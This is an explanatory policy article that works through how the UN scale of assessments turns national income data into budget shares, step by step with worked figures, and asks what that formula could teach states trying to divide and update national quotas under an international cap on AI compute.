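# The UN scale of assessments as a model for updating national compute quotas by formula

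## What is the UN scale of assessments, and why compare it with compute quotas?

The scale of assessments is the table that sets the percentage of the United Nations regular budget each member state must pay. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat, adopts a new table every three years. The current one, for 2025 to 2027, is in the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024). The United States pays 22 per cent, China 20.004 per cent and Japan 6.930 per cent, and the ten largest contributors together pay about 72 per cent. Bhutan, Nauru and Tuvalu are among the states that pay 0.001 per cent each. Each percentage is a state's assessment rate, and a point is one percentage point of the whole budget. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) put the 2026 budget at $3.45 billion, so a point is worth roughly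 $34.5 million and the smallest share about $34,500.

Compute is the processing capacity that companies and laboratories use to train and run AI systems. Researchers have proposed international limits on it, though none is in force as of December 2026. If states ever agreed on a world total, they would have to divide it among themselves, and a division that seemed reasonable at signing would soon be out of date. Few other bodies have done anything like this for as long and with as many states as the UN. It has divided its expenses among its members since 1946, and it has updated their shares with the same formula for a quarter of a century.

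### Who prepares the scale and who decides it

The legal basis for the scale is a single sentence in the UN Charter, Article 17, paragraph 2, under which members bear the organization's expenses "as apportioned by the General Assembly". Paragraph 1, which the United Nations' *About Finance and Budget* also reproduces, gives the Assembly the power to approve the budget. The Charter does not set members' percentage shares or a method for calculating them.

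The UN apportions its expenses among member states according to their capacity to pay. Rule 160 of the General Assembly's *Rules of procedure* qualifies this principle with the word "broadly". The Assembly has relied on that qualifier, since it sets a maximum rate for the richest member, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the principle. Under the same rule, once the Assembly has fixed a scale, it makes no general revision for at least three years unless states' relative capacity to pay has clearly and substantially changed.

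Four bodies handle each new scale. The UN Statistics Division, an office of the Secretariat, gathers national accounts from governments and runs the calculation. The Committee on Contributions reviews the data and the method and prepares the scale. The Assembly appoints the committee's 18 experts, each of a different nationality, for three-year terms. All member states then negotiate in the Fifth Committee, the Assembly's budget committee, and the Assembly adopts the outcome as a resolution.

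The Committee on Contributions meets every year for three to four weeks, usually in June, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* page. In June 2024 it ran new data through the existing formula and printed the results "for information" in its *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024). A table like this, which applies the agreed formula to the latest data before any political decision, is called a machine scale. The Fifth Committee considered the report at the Assembly's main session that autumn, and the Assembly adopted the new scale on 24 December, eight days before it took effect. The next round is in the autumn of 2027, and the Assembly has asked the Committee on Contributions to review the method again by then.

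The experts can only advise the Assembly, and they try to reach the broadest possible agreement without voting. The Assembly decides the scale, and it reaffirmed its sole right to do so in the 2024 resolution. Member states must then pay what they are assessed. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a state whose arrears reach two full years of contributions loses its vote in the Assembly, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the state's control.

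### The data, the formula and the chosen numbers

The Assembly's resolution lists the elements of the scale in a single paragraph, although they are of different kinds. Most confusion about "the formula" comes from failing to distinguish them.

The data are national statistics, the most important of which is gross national income (GNI), the income of a country's residents. The formula also uses population, external debt and exchange rates. These figures change every year, regardless of what diplomats want.

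The formula turns the statistics into percentages by averaging several years of income, granting relief to indebted and poorer states, and applying limits. The Assembly could rewrite it at any session but usually carries it over. It settled the present method for the 2001–2003 scale and has used it for the eight scales since, partly out of inertia. In 2024 the Committee on Contributions noted that the Assembly had given it no recent guidance on method, so the Committee reviewed the existing elements again.

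Some of the numbers in the formula had to be chosen. The highest permitted rate, or ceiling, is 22 per cent, and the lowest, or floor, is 0.001 per cent. The least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest and most vulnerable economies, have a separate ceiling of 0.010 per cent. Another chosen number, the gradient of 80 per cent, sets the size of the relief for states with low income per person. The Assembly set the 22 per cent ceiling by decision rather than deriving it from statistics, lowering it in steps from 39.89 per cent in 1946.

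A state's rate can change because incomes change or because members change the ceiling. If China's income grows faster than the world's, its rate tends to rise without any government making a concession. When the General Assembly lowered the ceiling from 25 to 22 per cent for the 2001–2003 scale, other members had to cover three more percentage points of the budget, so the change had to be negotiated. A rule can adjust rates for changes in income, but it can't determine how high the ceiling should be.

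### Compute, caps and quotas

Engineers measure compute in two ways, and proposals for limits use both. The first is the total number of arithmetic steps in a training run, the process that produces an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The second is a data centre's capacity, the speed at which its chips can work, given in FLOP per second or in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why regulators have turned to compute rather than to data or algorithms: large training runs need power and buildings that outsiders can detect, governments can deny access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted.

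A compute cap is an agreed limit on total compute, and a compute quota is the share of that total that one state may use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If states capped the stock at 20 million, a one per cent quota would allow a country 200,000 chips.

Quotas would need updating because the distribution of compute is shifting. In May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank. Carnegie nonetheless calls this lead fragile. Grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition hold back American construction, while China is mobilizing to close the gap and the Gulf states are trying to attract developers with energy and capital. Companies and governments worldwide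 are investing almost $1 trillion in data centres in 2026. If states had frozen their shares in May 2025, they would have fixed that month's American lead in a treaty, and a country that started building its first large cluster a year later would have had almost no quota for running it.

The total amount of compute allowed would also become outdated, for different reasons. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled roughly every six months. The European Union's AI Act nevertheless uses a fixed threshold, placing extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act allows for revision of that threshold but, as Ansari points out, has no formula for adjusting it automatically. States could revise a limit without revising the shares under it, or the shares without the limit. The UN General Assembly approves the size of the budget in one decision and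 apportions it in another, so the scale offers a precedent for updating shares but not for deciding how much compute the world should permit.

### What published proposals contain

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, all of which specify enforcement or verification in some detail. Four of them set compute thresholds: Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The other four focus on how to check compliance and do not specify a threshold.

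| Proposal | Training run prohibited above | Training run licensed or monitored above | Cluster prohibited above | Cluster licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | – | 16 H100 chips |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

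Every figure in the table applies to one training run or one cluster, whereas a national cap would apply to a country's total. Under a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP per run, a country could complete a thousand runs of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, or 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP altogether, and stay within the limit.

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) uses "global compute cap" to mean a ban on developing any AI system above an agreed threshold, not a limit on total compute that could be shared out. Scholefield and colleagues (2025) reviewed the treaty literature in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found the same general design, which sets a threshold for training compute and regulates the systems that exceed it.

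Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies they found into 34 categories, from on-site inspectors to whistleblower protection, and none of these involves dividing a total among states. This is good evidence that national quotas are not a standard part of such proposals. Someone may still have suggested them, because the two researchers catalogued verification and enforcement and left out proposals mainly about institutional design, where a sharing rule would most naturally belong. The use of nuclear agreements as models may explain why quotas are missing. Ansari notes how often authors in this field invoke the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nuclear inspection is more useful as a model for catching violations than for dividing a supply.

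Some proposals do set totals. Al Ramiah and colleagues and Scher and colleagues would both cap chip production, according to the comparison, so someone would have to decide who receives the chips. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 as a recommendation to governments, goes further and includes worldwide caps for different kinds of use. One cap would limit the most private form of consumer AI service, in which providers keep no record of what users type, to 100,000 H100-equivalents. In Scott Alexander's summary of the scenario, *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and rate. Other countries join later with something less than a full vote, in exchange for data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. The summary has no formula for national shares.

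Among written proposals, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) comes closest to a quota system. It proposes that a governing body hand out yearly allowances, in units of electrical power, for running AI models. However, the allowances would go to companies rather than countries, and the body could be a national regulator. Governments have come closer in practice, through export controls. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion capped compute exports to most countries, though the United States has since rescinded it. The United States set these limits on other countries' purchases by itself, without an agreed total.

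### Fixed, renegotiated or indexed shares

States that wanted to divide a compute cap could fix their shares once, which would avoid further talks until the shares became so outdated that some members threatened to leave. They could instead reopen the shares at set intervals. This would keep the shares current but require a full negotiation each time, in which a state could trade its consent for concessions on unrelated matters. Or they could agree on a formula that updates the shares using new data.

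This last method, called indexation, ties a share or payment to a published statistic, the index variable, so that it changes when the statistic does. The UN formula now uses indexation to determine which states are poor enough for relief. The threshold was long a dollar figure, which stayed at $1,000 of income per person from 1948 to 1973 and which the Assembly afterwards had to decide to raise. Since the 1995–1997 scale, the threshold has been the world average income per person, so it changes without a new decision. Export controls can also use indexation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) described a US rule of January 2026 that limits sales of each advanced AI chip to China to 50 per cent of that chip's sales in the United States. The limit rises with American sales, without the two countries having to negotiate a new figure.

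*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, argues for settling such procedures in advance. It objects that the scenario has elaborate mechanisms for making compute visible but almost none for resolving disputes between governments, whose leaders at one point simply bargain and threaten over the telephone. It argues that agreements exist to narrow the scope for bargaining, and that states will hesitate to sign one that doesn't. A co-author of the scenario replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that openness about research, with governments improvising case by case, would already improve on the present. He also invited critics to propose something better than realpolitik.

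An indexed quota might do one narrow part of that job. It could reduce bargaining, or it could just move the bargaining from the shares to the formula and the statistics behind them. UN practice has some relevance here because it is halfway between renegotiation and indexation. The formula produces a new table of shares every three years, but the member states must still agree to adopt it. Each member state wants a small share because its share determines what it pays, whereas each holder of a compute quota would want a large one.

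## How does the formula turn national income into a share?

The calculation starts with each state's GNI and produces a percentage to three decimal places. The UN Statistics Division runs the whole calculation twice, once with three years of data and once with six, and averages the two results. For the 2025–2027 scale, those periods were 2020–2022 and 2017–2022.

Shares always add up to 100 percent, so any step that lowers one state's share has to raise another's. In UN language, the states whose shares rise absorb the adjustment. Much of the calculation consists of rules about which states absorb each adjustment. These rules are easy to miss because they are in a technical annex to the 2024 report of the UN Committee on Contributions, not in the resolution in which the General Assembly adopted the current scale. The annex describes the method used for the 2022–2024 scale, and that method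 has not changed since.

A UN briefing on the scale gives figures for Australia and Bangladesh at each step of the six-year run. The table compares those figures with the averages of both runs, which the Committee published for every member state. All figures are percentages of the total.

| Share after each step | Australia, six-year run | Australia, average of both runs | Bangladesh, six-year run | Bangladesh, average of both runs |
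|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁: share of world GNI | 1.609 | 1.621 | 0.445 | 0.460 |
| s₂: debt-burden adjustment | 1.628 | 1.641 | 0.440 | 0.455 |
| s₃: low per capita income adjustment | 1.999 | 1.940 | 0.160 | 0.169 |
| s₄: floor | 1.998 | 1.940 | 0.160 | 0.168 |
| s₅: ceiling for least developed countries | 2.004 | 1.946 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| s₆: maximum ceiling | 2.088 | 2.040 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Australia is rich and its share is far below the 22 per cent ceiling, so it absorbs part of nearly every adjustment. Bangladesh is large but poor, and it is subject to a special maximum rate because it is a least developed country.

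### From national accounts to a share of world income

Governments report their GNI in their own currencies. The Statistics Division converts each year's figure to US dollars at that year's average exchange rate, which is the market rate for all but a few states. Let N be a state's GNI in national currency for one year, e the number of currency units that bought one dollar in that year, and n the number of years in the base period. The state's average income is then

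G = (N₁/e₁ + N₂/e₂ + … + Nₙ/eₙ) / n

and its share of world income is

s₁ = 100 × G / (sum of G over all member states)

The formula first converts national income to dollars, so the exchange rate affects a state's share as much as its income does. Suppose a state's residents earn 900 billion crowns every year. At three crowns to the dollar, the formula counts this income as $300 billion. If the crown weakens to four to the dollar, the same income counts as $225 billion, and the state's share falls by about a quarter.

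If the calculation ended here, every state would pay the same proportion of its income. On the average of both runs, the United States would pay 24.976 per cent of the budget and Bangladesh would pay 0.460 per cent, 46 times its present rate. The UN Committee on Contributions treats income as only a first approximation of capacity to pay.

### Deducting debt

The debt-burden adjustment applies to states whose income per person is below the World Bank's line for high-income economies. The line used for this scale averaged $13,017. For each of these states, the Statistics Division deducts 12.5 per cent of total external debt from each year's income:

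A = G − 0.125 × (average external debt over the base period)

For every other state, A = G. The 12.5 per cent represents repayment of principal, assuming a country pays off its foreign debt in eight equal yearly instalments. The formula does not deduct interest because GNI already excludes interest paid abroad.

The Division then recalculates all the shares from the reduced incomes:

s₂ = 100 × A / (sum of A over all member states)

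The formula spreads the cost of this relief across states without explicitly billing any of them, which the UN calls indirect redistribution. The deductions shrink the world total by about 1.2 per cent, so every share rises by about that much before a state's own deduction is subtracted. Australia has no deduction, and its share in the six-year run rises from 1.609 to 1.628 per cent. Bangladesh's falls from 0.445 to 0.440 per cent, which implies a deduction of a little over 2 per cent of its income.

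A state can therefore qualify for the adjustment and still see its share rise. A state with an income of $100 billion and a foreign debt of $40 billion would deduct $5 billion, or 5 per cent of its income, and its share would fall by nearly 4 per cent. If it owed only $8 billion, it would deduct 1 per cent of its income, less than the general rise in shares, and its share would go up slightly. This happened to three of the 124 states that the adjustment covered, according to the UN Committee on Contributions. Iran's share, for example, rose from 0.586 to 0.592 per cent at this step. In total, the step moves 0.766 percentage points, far less than the next one.

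### Relief for states with low income per person

The low per capita income adjustment brings population into the calculation. The Statistics Division first works out the threshold, T, by dividing the income of all member states over the base period by their population over the same years:

T = (total GNI, all states and years) / (total population, all states and years)

This gives $11,473 for the six-year run and $11,897 for the three-year run. T is the income of the average person rather than of the average country, and because rich countries pull it up, most states fall below it: 133 of 193 in the six-year run. The Division then calculates each state's own income per person, y, after the deduction for debt. A state below the threshold has its share multiplied by a factor that depends on how far below it is:

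s₃ = s₂ × [1 − 0.8 × (T − y)/T], if y is below T

The fraction (T − y)/T is the gap between the state's income per person and the world average, as a proportion of that average. Multiplying the gap by the gradient, 0.8, gives the reduction. In the Committee's illustration, the world average is $5,000 and a state's income per person is $1,000. The gap is therefore 80 per cent, and the reduction is 0.8 times that, or 64 per cent.

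Bangladesh's share drops from 0.440 to 0.160 at this step, a cut of almost 64 per cent as well. Working backwards, this corresponds to a debt-adjusted income of roughly $2,350 per person:

1 − 0.8 × (11,473 − 2,350)/11,473 = 0.364

0.440 × 0.364 = 0.160

The factor can also be written as 0.2 + 0.8y/T, which makes its range easier to see. A state just under the threshold keeps almost all of its share. A state at half the world average keeps 60 per cent, one at a tenth of the average keeps 28 per cent, and one with almost no income would keep 20 per cent. A poor state growing faster than the rest of the world therefore pays more, both because its share of world income rises and because it keeps a larger part of that share at this step.

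The comparison is inconsistent because the state's income per person, y, is net of the debt deduction, whereas the threshold, T, is not. A state with exactly average income and some foreign debt therefore counts as below average. If the Statistics Division deducted debt from the threshold too, T for the six-year run would be $11,335, and the step would move 8.277 points rather than 8.537. No state would switch between receiving relief and absorbing it. The inconsistency adds a small amount, about a quarter of a point, to the combined share of the states that absorb the relief. According to the United Nations, the Committee has agreed that deducting debt from the threshold is a possible alternative, and it noted the option again in June 2025.

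### Who pays for that relief

Until 1979, all member states shared the cost of the low-income adjustment, including those that received it. A state slightly below the threshold could then pay more towards other states' relief than it gained from its own. To prevent this, the UN has since charged the cost only to states above the threshold, and it leaves out the state at the maximum ceiling, which is the United States. For each remaining state,

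s₃ = s₂ × (1 + L/R), if y is above T

Here L is the total relief in points, and R is the combined share of the states that absorb it. In the six-year run, L was 8.537 and R was 37.540, so every absorbing state's share rose by 22.7 per cent. That takes Australia from 1.628 to 1.999. (Multiplying the rounded figures gives 1.998.)

The formula leaves out the richest member because the ceiling would make its participation pointless for other rich states and costly for poor ones. Before this step, the United States had a share of 25.118 per cent in the six-year run. If it absorbed relief like the others, it would take on about 3.4 points and reach 28.5 per cent. A few steps later, the ceiling would bring it back to 22 per cent, and the calculation would spread those 3.4 points over nearly all other members. The states that had just received relief would therefore pay for part of their own discount.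 On the six-year figures, and ignoring the smaller limits, their combined share would be about 1.4 points higher. More than half of that increase would fall on China, which was still below the threshold in this run.

However, the exclusion begins only at the low-income step. The debt step treats the United States like any other member, and its share rises from 24.976 to 25.283 per cent in the averaged table. The ceiling later passes those 0.307 points on to other members, some of them indebted. Indebted states are therefore not protected from paying for a little of their own debt relief, although the method does protect poor states from paying for their own income relief.

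The exclusion also explains a figure that would mislead anyone trying to reproduce the calculation. The UN Committee on Contributions reports that the low-income step produces "a uniform increase of 13.6 per cent" for states above the threshold, and it illustrates this with the six-year base period. Australia's increase in that same run is well over 20 per cent. The number of points is the same in both cases, but the group that shares them is different:

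8.537 / 62.658 = 13.6 per cent, with the United States in the group

8.537 / 37.540 = 22.7 per cent, without it

The 13.6 per cent figure assumes that all states above the threshold absorb the relief. But the Committee's annex excludes the ceiling state, the United States, whose share in the table of results is 25.283 per cent both before and after the step. For a finance ministry estimating its bill, 22.7 per cent is therefore the right figure for the six-year run.

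Doubling the averages in the first table and subtracting the six-year figures gives approximate results for the three-year run. Australia's share rises from about 1.654 to 1.881 per cent at the low-income step, an increase of about 13.7 per cent. The resemblance to the Committee's 13.6 per cent is a coincidence. The rise is smaller mainly because China was above the threshold in the three-year run, so it absorbed relief instead of receiving it. China has more than 18 per cent of world income, so including it made the absorbing group about 50 per cent larger. The group also no longer had to cover a reduction for China.

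### The floor and the two ceilings

The formula then applies three limits in a set order. Each one sets some states' rates at a fixed figure and spreads the difference over other states in proportion to their shares. If x points are added to states with a combined share of R, each of those states' shares is multiplied by (R + x)/R. When points are taken away, x is negative.

The floor comes first, raising any share below 0.001 per cent to that level. In the latest data this affected 14 states, among them Nauru, Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands. The other states' shares fell slightly to compensate, except that of the United States, which was again left out. The step shifts less than 0.014 percentage points in total, because no state can rise by more than 0.001. In the six-year run, it lowers Australia's share from 1.999 to 1.998 per cent.

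The next limit is the ceiling of 0.010 per cent for least developed countries. In the six-year run, it reduces Bangladesh's share from 0.160 to 0.010 per cent, a cut of almost 94 per cent from what was left after the income relief. Seven other least developed countries reach the same limit: Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Myanmar, Nepal, Uganda and Tanzania. As long as the earlier steps leave these states above 0.010 per cent, they have no effect on the final rate. Bangladesh's share of world income rose from 0.340 per cent in the data for the 2022–2024 scale to 0.460 per cent in the data for the present one, yet its rate was 0.010 per cent both times.

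Other members, except the United States and the states at the floor, take on the percentage points that this ceiling removes. This raises Australia's share from 1.998 to 2.004 per cent.

Last comes the maximum ceiling. The calculation reduces the share of the United States from 25.118 to 22 per cent in the six-year run, which leaves 3.118 points to spread over the others. States at the floor and least developed countries at 0.010 per cent do not absorb any of these points. All other members do, with a combined share of about 74.8 per cent, so their shares rise by a little over 4 per cent:

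2.004 × (74.8 + 3.118) / 74.8 = 2.088

Poor states are exempt from paying for low-income relief, but most of them help pay for the ceiling on the American share. The ceiling raises India's share from 1.055 to 1.106 per cent in the averaged table, even though India's income per person is less than a fifth of the world average. On the 2026 budget, that increase is almost $1.8 million a year. China's share rises the most, by 0.630 percentage points.

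The group that absorbs the points therefore changes from step to step. The point figures in this table are from the UN Committee on Contributions' averaged results, except the upper bound for the floor.

| Step | Whose share goes down | Points moved | Whose share goes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-burden adjustment | 121 states with foreign debt | 0.766 | All others, through recalculated shares |
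| Low per capita income adjustment | 130 states with low income per person | 7.897 | States above the threshold, except the United States |
| Floor | All others, except the United States | Under 0.014 | 14 states below 0.001 per cent |
| Ceiling for least developed countries | 8 least developed countries | 0.219 | All others, except states at the floor and the United States |
| Maximum ceiling | The United States | 3.283 | All others, except states at the floor and least developed countries at 0.010 per cent |

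The low-income step benefits 130 states in this run and 133 in the six-year run because a state can receive relief in one run but help pay for it in the other. The averaged table shows only the net result.

### Averaging the two runs

The last step is simple. A state's assessment rate is the mean of its results in the two runs:

assessment rate = (s₆ from the three-year run + s₆ from the six-year run) / 2

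Australia had 2.088 per cent in the six-year run and about 1.992 per cent in the three-year run, so it pays the average, 2.040 per cent. Bangladesh had 0.010 per cent in both and pays 0.010 per cent.

The years 2020 to 2022 count for more than 2017 to 2019 because they appear in both runs. Each has a weight of one third in the three-year run and one sixth in the six-year run, which averages to a quarter. The years 2017 to 2019 appear only in the six-year run, with a weight of one sixth each, so their final weight is a twelfth each. The most recent three years therefore make up 75 per cent of the result and the earlier three 25 per cent. These weights are approximate because each run averages dollars rather than percentages, which gives somewhat more influence to years with higher dollar incomes, and because the threshold can magnify small differences.

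The weighted average of the data years is 2020.25, and the middle year of the scale is 2026, so states in effect pay according to their incomes of almost six years earlier. Two of those years come from the delay in collecting national accounts, since 2022 was the latest year with usable data when the Committee met in June 2024. The rest comes from averaging over past years and from keeping the table in force for three years.

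Some members of the UN Committee on Contributions have suggested averaging the three-year and six-year incomes first and then going through the steps once, which they see as just a simpler way of doing the same calculation. Other members want to keep two separate runs. The Committee found that a single run was feasible but distributed the points somewhat differently.

China shows how the difference can arise. Its income per person averaged $11,683 across the two base periods, just below the world average of $11,685, and deducting debt puts it further below. In a single run on those averages, China would have received a small reduction for low income and been exempt from helping to cover other states' reductions. In two separate runs, it fell below the threshold once and above it once, and the low-income step raised its averaged share from 18.354 to 19.319 per cent. The order of averaging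 matters here because the formula treats states differently on either side of the threshold. It would hardly matter if every step only multiplied each state's share by a constant.

### What a rich state ends up paying

The adopted rates are easiest to judge against the starting point, each state's share of world income.

| Member state | Share of world GNI (per cent) | Assessment rate, 2025–2027 (per cent) | Difference |
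|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.976 | 22.000 | −12% |
| China | 18.448 | 20.004 | +8% |
| Japan | 5.500 | 6.930 | +26% |
| Germany | 4.521 | 5.692 | +26% |
| Australia | 1.621 | 2.040 | +26% |
| Brazil | 1.864 | 1.411 | −24% |
| India | 3.153 | 1.106 | −65% |
| Bangladesh | 0.460 | 0.010 | −98% |

Japan, Germany and Australia have the same percentage difference, although their economies differ greatly in size. All three are above the threshold in both runs, and none receives debt relief or reaches a ceiling, so every step multiplies their shares by the same factors. The United States, the richest contributor, is the only country that pays less than its share of world income without being poor or indebted.

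Australia pays 0.419 percentage points more than its share of world income, or about $14.5 million a year at the 2026 value of a point. Relief for states with low income per person accounts for 0.299 of those points, and the ceiling on the American share accounts for 0.094. Debt relief and the ceiling for least developed countries account for the remaining 0.026. Rich members' complaints about subsidizing poorer ones therefore have some basis, but more than a fifth of Australia's extra payment covers the reduction for the United States.

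The UN Committee on Contributions reported in 2022 that some of its members were concerned that most states above the threshold were paying about 30 per cent more than their share of world income. That was accurate for the 2022–2024 scale, in which Australia and Germany each paid 31 per cent more. It also fits the six-year run for the current scale, where Australia's rate of 2.088 per cent is 30 per cent above its income share of 1.609 per cent. In the three-year run, the excess is only about 22 per cent because China helps to absorb the relief. The average of the two runs is 26 per cent. If China is above the threshold in both runs at the next update and little else changes, the extra charge on other rich states will fall towards 22 per cent without any of them negotiating for it.

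## How far do shares move when only the data change?

The General Assembly has used the same formula for nine scales in a row, from 2001–2003 to 2025–2027. Incomes, populations, debts and exchange rates all changed in that time, so the record comes close to an experiment on how far new data alone can move shares.

The table shows six members' rates, as percentages of the regular budget, from resolutions the UN General Assembly adopted in 2000, 2012 and 2024. The first column averages the rates for 2001, 2002 and 2003, which differed slightly.

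| Member state | 2001–2003 | 2013–2015 | 2025–2027 | Change since 2001–2003, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.539 | 5.148 | 20.004 | +18.465 |
| Japan | 19.605 | 10.833 | 6.930 | −12.675 |
| United States | 22.000 | 22.000 | 22.000 | 0 |
| Germany | 9.813 | 7.141 | 5.692 | −4.121 |
| India | 0.343 | 0.666 | 1.106 | +0.763 |
| Brazil | 2.238 | 2.934 | 1.411 | −0.827 |

China pays 13 times the percentage it paid at the start. On the 2026 budget, it would owe about $53 million at its old rate and owes $690 million at its present one. Japan would owe $676 million at its old rate and owes $239 million now. Governments did not have to agree on a new principle to make these changes. The Fifth Committee approved the 2013–2015 scale without a vote, and the UN General Assembly noted in the resolution that the results reflected changes in members' relative economic situations.

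The first column isolates the effect of changing data slightly less well than the others. In 2000 the UN General Assembly noted that the formula would raise some members' rates substantially, and it softened those increases with transitional measures. This is probably why Brazil's rate went from 2.231 per cent in 2001 to 2.093 in 2002 and 2.390 in 2003. The rates of China, Japan and Germany hardly differ from year to year, so the long-run comparison still holds.

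Rates stay fixed for three years and then move all at once. Japan's rate fell from 19.468 per cent in 2006 to 16.624 per cent in 2007 (Congressional Research Service, 2008). By 2010 it was 12.530 per cent (Congressional Research Service, 2013).

Brazil's rate rose to 3.823 per cent in 2016–2018 and has since fallen by 63 per cent. Judging by figures from the UN Committee on Contributions, the exchange rate contributed more to the fall than slow growth did. Between 2017 and 2022, Brazil's output in dollars grew by 1.4 per cent a year and the world's by 4.7 per cent. Slower real growth accounts for 1.2 percentage points of that gap. The other 2.1 points come from prices, which rose by 6.7 per cent a year in Brazilian currency but not at all in dollars, because the currency was losing value.

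### A fixed ceiling with a changing cost

The American rate stayed at the 22 per cent ceiling throughout, but the number of percentage points that the ceiling shifted to other members changed. That number is the American share after the debt adjustment, minus 22. The UN Committee on Contributions published it for each scale since 2007–2009. The last column converts the points to dollars at the size of the 2026 budget.

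| Scale | American share before the ceiling (per cent) | Points passed to other members | Value on the 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | 30.467 | 8.467 | $292 million |
| 2010–2012 | 27.625 | 5.625 | $194 million |
| 2013–2015 | 24.489 | 2.489 | $86 million |
| 2016–2018 | 22.762 | 0.762 | $26 million |
| 2019–2021 | 23.838 | 1.838 | $63 million |
| 2022–2024 | 24.841 | 2.841 | $98 million |
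| 2025–2027 | 25.283 | 3.283 | $113 million |

In 2016–2018 the ceiling had almost no effect. If the American share of world income had fallen by one more point, the United States' share would have been below 22 per cent going into the low-income step. Instead its share of world income recovered, and the ceiling's cost to other members more than quadrupled by 2025. The 22 per cent ceiling was worth 11 times as much to the United States in 2007–2009 as in 2016–2018. When states write a limit into a formula as a fixed number, they agree to a concession without knowing how large it will be, and the same would be true of a maximum compute quota.

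Older UN documents give higher figures for the same scales. In 2017 the United Nations put the cost at 11.907 points for 2007–2009 and 3.938 for 2016–2018. Both series are lowest in 2016–2018, but they cannot be joined because the older one also includes the low-income relief that the United States would have absorbed without its exemption.

### How old the data are

The data behind the present scale have an average year of about 2020.25, so they were 4.75 years old in 2025, the scale's first year. By the middle of 2027 they will be 6.75 years old. If the next scale uses data for 2020 to 2025, the average age of the data will drop back to 4.75 years in 2028 and then rise again.

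Averaging over past years accounts for only 1.75 of those 6.75 years. Even if the Assembly used a single year of income, the data would be five years old in 2027.

The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions, 85th session (2–20 June 2025)* (2025) includes an annex with results from rerunning the formula on newer data, but these results will not change any country's bill before 2028. Some members want to apply such updates every year.

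Age matters only to the extent that a state grows faster or slower than the rest of the world. Suppose a state's share of world income rises by 3 per cent a year. After 6.75 years its true share is 22 per cent higher than the one in the formula:

1.03^6.75 = 1.22

Because the data are out of date, a state whose share shrinks by 3 per cent a year pays on a share about 23 per cent too high. This delay favours rising economies when states are splitting a bill, but it would favour declining ones under a compute quota, where a larger share is an advantage. On the same calendar, a 2027 quota table would not count a country's first large data centre if it was built in 2023.

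The UN has tolerated longer delays. The 1983–1985 scale averaged income from 1971 to 1980, so by 1985 the data were on average 9.5 years old. The present mix of three and six years was a compromise between members who wanted short base periods and members who wanted long ones, and the UN Committee on Contributions still hears both arguments. Supporters of long periods want to smooth out sharp yearly swings in income, while supporters of short ones want rates to reflect what states can pay now, especially after a war, a natural disaster or a pandemic. The choice between them is political, because the UN Statistics Division told the Committee that no particular length is technically superior, though the base period affects the results more than any other element.

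### Jumps at the income threshold

Averaging makes most states' rates move gradually, but a state's rate can jump when it crosses the low-income threshold.

Below the threshold, growth has a magnified effect on a state's rate because a higher income per person also shrinks its discount. Between the last two scales, India's share of world income in the data rose by 3.5 per cent, while its rate rose by 5.9 per cent. A state that reaches the threshold has no discount left and starts paying for other states' discounts, which adds 22.7 per cent to its result in the current six-year run. One extra dollar of income per person can therefore raise that result by more than a fifth.

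Between two scales the change can be larger still. Take a state whose income per person is 20 per cent below the world average at one update and just above it at the next. It begins with a reduction of 0.8 × 20 = 16 per cent and ends with an increase of 22.7 per cent:

1.227 / 0.84 = 1.46

Its share goes up by 46 per cent, before counting any growth in its share of world income.

China is the largest case so far. Its rate rose by 31.1 per cent at the last update, from 15.254 to 20.004 per cent, although its share of world income rose by only 10.6 per cent. It had paid 91 per cent of its income share and now pays 108 per cent. At the old ratio, its rate would be about 16.9 per cent. So about 3.1 of the 4.75 additional points come from China's new position under the adjustments rather than from growth in its income share. Those 3.1 points are worth $108 million on the 2026 budget.

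China crossed the threshold only in the three-year run, and the averaged results imply that it also reached the 22 per cent ceiling in that run. In the last step of a run, every state that pays for the American reduction should see the same proportional rise. But Germany's averaged share rises by 4.8 per cent at that step and China's by only 3.3 per cent, which a cap on China in the three-year run would explain. China's results would then be 22 per cent in the three-year run and about 18 per cent in the six-year run. The effect is easy to miss because the averaged table shows a reduction only for the United States. If China's share of world income holds and it is above the threshold in both runs next time, its rate could come close to 22 per cent.

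These jumps also occur in other organizations that use the UN scale. Health Policy Watch's *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* reported that the new scale would raise China's share of World Health Organization (WHO) dues from 15 to 20 per cent, just as WHO proposed higher fees for all members. China resisted the planned increase.

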